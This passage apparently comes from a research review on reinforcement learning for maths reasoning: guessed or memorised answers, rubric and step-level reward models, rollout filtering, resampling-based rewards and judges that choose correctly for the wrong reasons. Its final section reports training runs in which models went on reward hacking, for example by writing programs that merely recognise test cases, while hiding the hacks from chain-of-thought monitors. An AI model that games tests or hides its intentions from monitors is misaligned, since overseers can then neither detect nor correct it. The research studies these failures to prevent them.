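| Overgeneralisation | Checks a rule for 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, writes the correct *x* = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question needs | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

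One solution can contain several of these flaws. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it (a miracle step), checked it only for *n* = 1, and declared it the only solution.

To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. The share was 83% for problems where the model's solution had miracle steps and 63% where it had other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model partly remembers answers from its earlier training data. They acknowledge that the evidence is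 correlational, and that the model may also use cues in the question to narrow down the options.

Larger models had the same problem. The researchers collected 32 questions on which the small model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered correctly, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, but used flawed reasoning for 4 of them. The same was true of 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 correct answers, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

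### Marking against a rubric

Mang and colleagues' remedy is the Rubric Reward Model, which marks a solution against a checklist written for that particular problem. It works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each training problem. The rubric might require the solver to check that a division is allowed, or to derive a result before using it. It must accept any valid method.
2. Gemini marks a sample of solutions from 0 to 10 against their rubrics.
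3. A model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict these marks from the problem, the rubric and the solution.
4. The solver trains on the predicted mark, divided by ten, instead of the outcome reward.

A right answer that gets a mark of 3 therefore earns 0.3 instead of 1. In a test of detecting flawed positives, the Rubric Reward Model had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a language model that had only a list of the six flaws. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the Rubric Reward Model gave full marks were flawed.

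On the 2024 AIME, the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of the solver's 1,024 attempts at a problem would have both the right answer and sound reasoning. It was 26.7% after training with the outcome reward and 62.6% after training with rubrics. Across the four test sets, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to the solver writing out more steps and so having more chances to make mistakes.

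Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the final solutions, so the solver may have learned to satisfy Gemini in particular. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (F1 score of 0.90), with no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. They could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of having a strong model as teacher. To do so, they would have needed Gemini to score solutions directly, which they estimate would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

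#### Marking each step

A single mark for the whole solution still rewards every step equally. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong.

Grading a whole solution can also reward a model for appearing careful. After the researchers trained a model with Rubrics as Rewards, an existing method of this kind, the model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps in 48.1% of its attempts at the 2025 AIME, often without finishing.

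Xie and colleagues had a language model match each item in the rubric to the step it concerns. Good practice and unusual insight earn credit, and known errors lose it. They compare the total for each step with the totals for the same-numbered step in other rollouts, then apply the result only to the tokens of that step:

advantage of a token = outcome advantage of the rollout + rubric score of its step.

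They calculate the two parts separately so noise in the rubric scores doesn't distort the comparison between right and wrong answers. The share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share stuck in self-correction loops fell to 26.5%. The researchers argue that the separation removes the incentive for these loops, but the rubric score still adds to the advantage, and the loops didn't disappear.

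### Filtering by step scores

Because a solver can learn to exploit a process reward model, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use its scores only to decide which rollouts to train on. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), has four steps:

1. Generate more rollouts than needed, and check the final answers with a program.
2. Have a process reward model score every step, and average the scores for each rollout.
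3. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and decide how many of each to keep so that the numbers are as equal as possible.
4. Keep the right answers with the highest step scores. Keep wrong answers either at random or by choosing those with the lowest step scores.

GRPO then trains on the kept rollouts with the ordinary outcome reward. In the earlier example, six of eight rollouts had the right answer and two of those six were flawed. If PROF keeps four rollouts, it takes two right answers and both wrong ones. It discards both flawed solutions if they have the lowest step scores among the right answers. They then have no effect on the solver's training, whereas FAPO's penalty can discourage such solutions. PROF also can't help when all eight answers are right, because every rollout it keeps has the same reward.

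The filter is far from precise. Before training, 26.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, according to Claude. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining right answers still had flawed reasoning.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests. "Blend" adds the step scores to the outcome reward.

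| Starting model | GRPO | Blend | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending in the step scores did worse than ignoring them. With blending, the solver learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average score. With PROF, solutions grew longer at a controlled rate.

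More filtering did not always improve accuracy. On Llama, using step scores to select wrong answers as well as right ones lowered accuracy below GRPO's. The process reward model was trained on Qwen's solutions, so its scores were probably less reliable for Llama's. The worst variant ranked right and wrong answers together. It discarded too many wrong solutions, because these often contain several good steps that raise their average score.

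PROF had a small effect on reasoning. After training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the GRPO model's right answers and 6% of the PROF model's. Ye and colleagues also took problems that both models had solved, restarted each solution from every step, and let the model finish it eight times. The PROF model's restarted solutions reached the right answer more often on all five tests.

Generating and scoring extra rollouts takes computing time, but training on fewer of them saves some. With the same total computing time, PROF still scored almost two points higher than GRPO.

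### Finishing the same reasoning again

Restarting a solution can also supply the reward itself. If a model guessed its answer, it will probably give a different answer when it finishes the same reasoning again. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA first measured how often this happens. They took solutions from two 30-billion-parameter models, cut off the last 10% of the reasoning, and had the models continue from there. When the problem was hard and the original solution was short and correct, the continuation reached the right answer only 74% of the time.

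A model can also make a new mistake when it continues sound reasoning, so this doesn't show that 26% of those solutions were guesses. But shorter original solutions had less reliable answers, so developers who give extra reward for brevity may be rewarding lucky guesses most of all. Many wrong solutions were also on the right track, since some of their continuations reached the correct answer.

The training method adds a second round of sampling to GRPO:

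1. Generate 16 rollouts for each question.
2. Keep the first 90% of the reasoning in each rollout, and generate eight continuations from that point.
3. Check the continuations with a program, and replace the rollout's reward with the share that are right.
4. If a rollout with a wrong answer now has a positive advantage, train on one of its correct continuations instead.

Suppose the two flawed positives in the earlier group of eight were guesses, and only two of the eight continuations from each were right.

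| Rollouts | Number | Right continuations | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, double rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 4 | 8 of 8 | +0.58 | +0.98 |
| Right answer, guessed | 2 | 2 of 8 | +0.58 | −0.70 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 0 of 8 | −1.73 | −1.26 |

The double rollout discourages the guesses that ordinary GRPO reinforces. In principle, it could also provide a signal when every answer in a group is right but some are guesses. But Qian and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right before training, so they did not test it on those.

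#### Results and cost

The table shows accuracy for one of the two models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B.

| Training | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | 2026 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per question | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts per question | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Double rollout | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

The third row shows that the benefit doesn't come just from sampling more. With 128 rollouts per question, GRPO learned from as many final answers as the double rollout and used eight times the usual compute for generation, but still did worse. The double rollout needs only about twice the usual compute, because each continuation is short. It also reached its best accuracy in fewer training steps in three of the four combinations of model and task.

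The other model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, gained less, scoring 90.0% on the 2026 AIME compared with 89.0% for GRPO. On coding problems, the double rollout had the highest score on the older of two sets for both models, but not on the newer one. For every method, the researchers reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on the tests in the table, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high. An AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 95.4% is a little more than one problem.

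Where to cut the reasoning matters. The next table gives results for the same model.

| Share of reasoning kept | 2026 AIME |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | Worse than the starting model |
| 50% | 94.8% |
| 75% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 95.4% |
| 99% | 90.6% |

An early cut mostly measures how hard the question is, since there is little reasoning to build on. After a very late cut, the remaining text often already contains the answer, so the continuations repeat it. The number of continuations mattered less. Two gave 94.6%, four 94.0%, eight 95.4% and sixteen 95.2%.

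#### Shortcuts that always work

The new reward measures how reliably a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer, not whether the reasoning is valid. Resampling exposes a guess because the answer changes between attempts, but a shortcut that works on every training question gives the right answer every time. If the two flawed rollouts in the example had used such a shortcut, all their continuations would have reached the right answer, and the flawed rollouts would have earned the same reward as the sound ones.

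A memorised answer would probably survive too, because the model could produce it again from almost any point. Every continuation starts from the same first 90% of the reasoning, so errors there lower the reward only if they tend to lead to wrong answers. Continuations can agree because they share a mistake, as can models trained on the same data, and that agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

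Qian and colleagues measured only final answers, so they don't show how much the reasoning improved. Their method's main advantage is that it needs no judge. A program checks the continuations, so the solver has no learned scorer to exploit.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Rubrics and step scores depend on a model that recognises good reasoning, but developers often train and test such models on their verdicts alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that a model judged this way can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They studied language models that compare two responses to a request, list their reasons and choose the better response.

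Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of a human expert's reasons that the judge also gives:

RC = (1/*N*) Σ *Sₖ* / *Rₖ*,

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *Rₖ* is the number of separate points the expert made in comparison *k*, and *Sₖ* is how many of them the judge matched. Another language model does the matching, and can give partial credit. Each of the judge's reasons may match only one of the expert's, so a single vague remark can't count several times.

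One request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred the second response and made four points, including that the first response never named the game and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. o3 matched three of the expert's four points, for a score of 75%. o3-mini matched none of them, and praised the second response for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of either response.

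Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 40% on this measure. A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because they may include valid points that the expert left out. The listed reasons also may not reflect how the judge reached its decision.

#### Training the judge

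Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. When they rewarded a judge only for choosing the same response as the expert, rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking the responses carefully had little effect on the reward, so the model replaced careful checks with remarks that took less work.

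Their alternative multiplies two rewards:

*R* = *R*(reasons) × *R*(choice).

*R*(reasons) gives credit for matching the expert's reasons, with more credit if the matches come early in the judge's list. Matching two of the expert's four points earns 0.5 if they are the judge's first two reasons, but only 0.16 if they are its fourth and fifth. The reward for the choice is 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. Using *R*(reasons) alone failed, because the judge then made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

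The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 37.2%, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, which was not in the training data. The judges also became more accurate. The larger one scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after training on choices alone. When the researchers used the two judges to train another model, the judge trained with the combined reward produced the model that wrote better.

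This remedy still depends on human judgement, because someone must write down the reasons. Wang and colleagues doubt that current models can replace people in this task, since even the best ones match human reasons poorly.

### When pressure hides the fault

Even an accurate judge can cause harm if the solver can satisfy it by changing what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, such as programs that merely recognise the test cases, was accidentally affected by the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

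During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the wording would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

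In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore likely caused the change. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

OpenAI had found a similar risk in 2025. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a language model that read o3-mini's reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacks in coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This worked even with a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. Adding such a monitor to the reward made the model being trained more capable and better behaved, as long as the optimisation was light. With enough optimisation, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

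#### What developers can do about it

Mowshowitz proposes training only on outcomes and never on the method used to detect misbehaviour. Google likewise does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. If a monitor plays no part in training, the model isn't rewarded for hiding anything from it. However, developers then can't use the monitor to correct the fault directly. If they repeatedly choose between training runs according to what the monitor finds, they also bring back some of the pressure towards hiding, much as choosing settings on a validation set lets information from that set into the model.

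A rubric for grading mathematical arguments is less vulnerable to this problem than a penalty for mentioning a hack. A model can delete the sentence "I will just recognise the test cases" without changing how its program works, but deleting the justification for a step in a proof leaves a gap, and a judge using a good rubric takes marks off for it. The model can still write a justification that sounds right but is wrong, so the protection depends on how well the judge can tell the difference.

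Persuasive writing is less likely to sway a program's verdict than a language model's. Verifiable process supervision used a chess engine to check individual claims, and the double rollout uses a program to check final answers. But a program can check only what someone has specified precisely, and even a true claim in the reasoning may not have determined the answer.

For everything else, developers can use one judge for training and a different one for testing. Ye and colleagues filtered rollouts with a Qwen model and used Claude to examine the results. Their drop from 8% to 6% is small, but it doesn't depend on the scorer they trained with. Mang and colleagues' 71% drop in miracle steps is much larger, but Gemini was involved in both training and testing. Their comparison with human experts makes Gemini's judgments more credible, but an examination by people or an unrelated model would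 be stronger evidence that the reasoning improved by that much.
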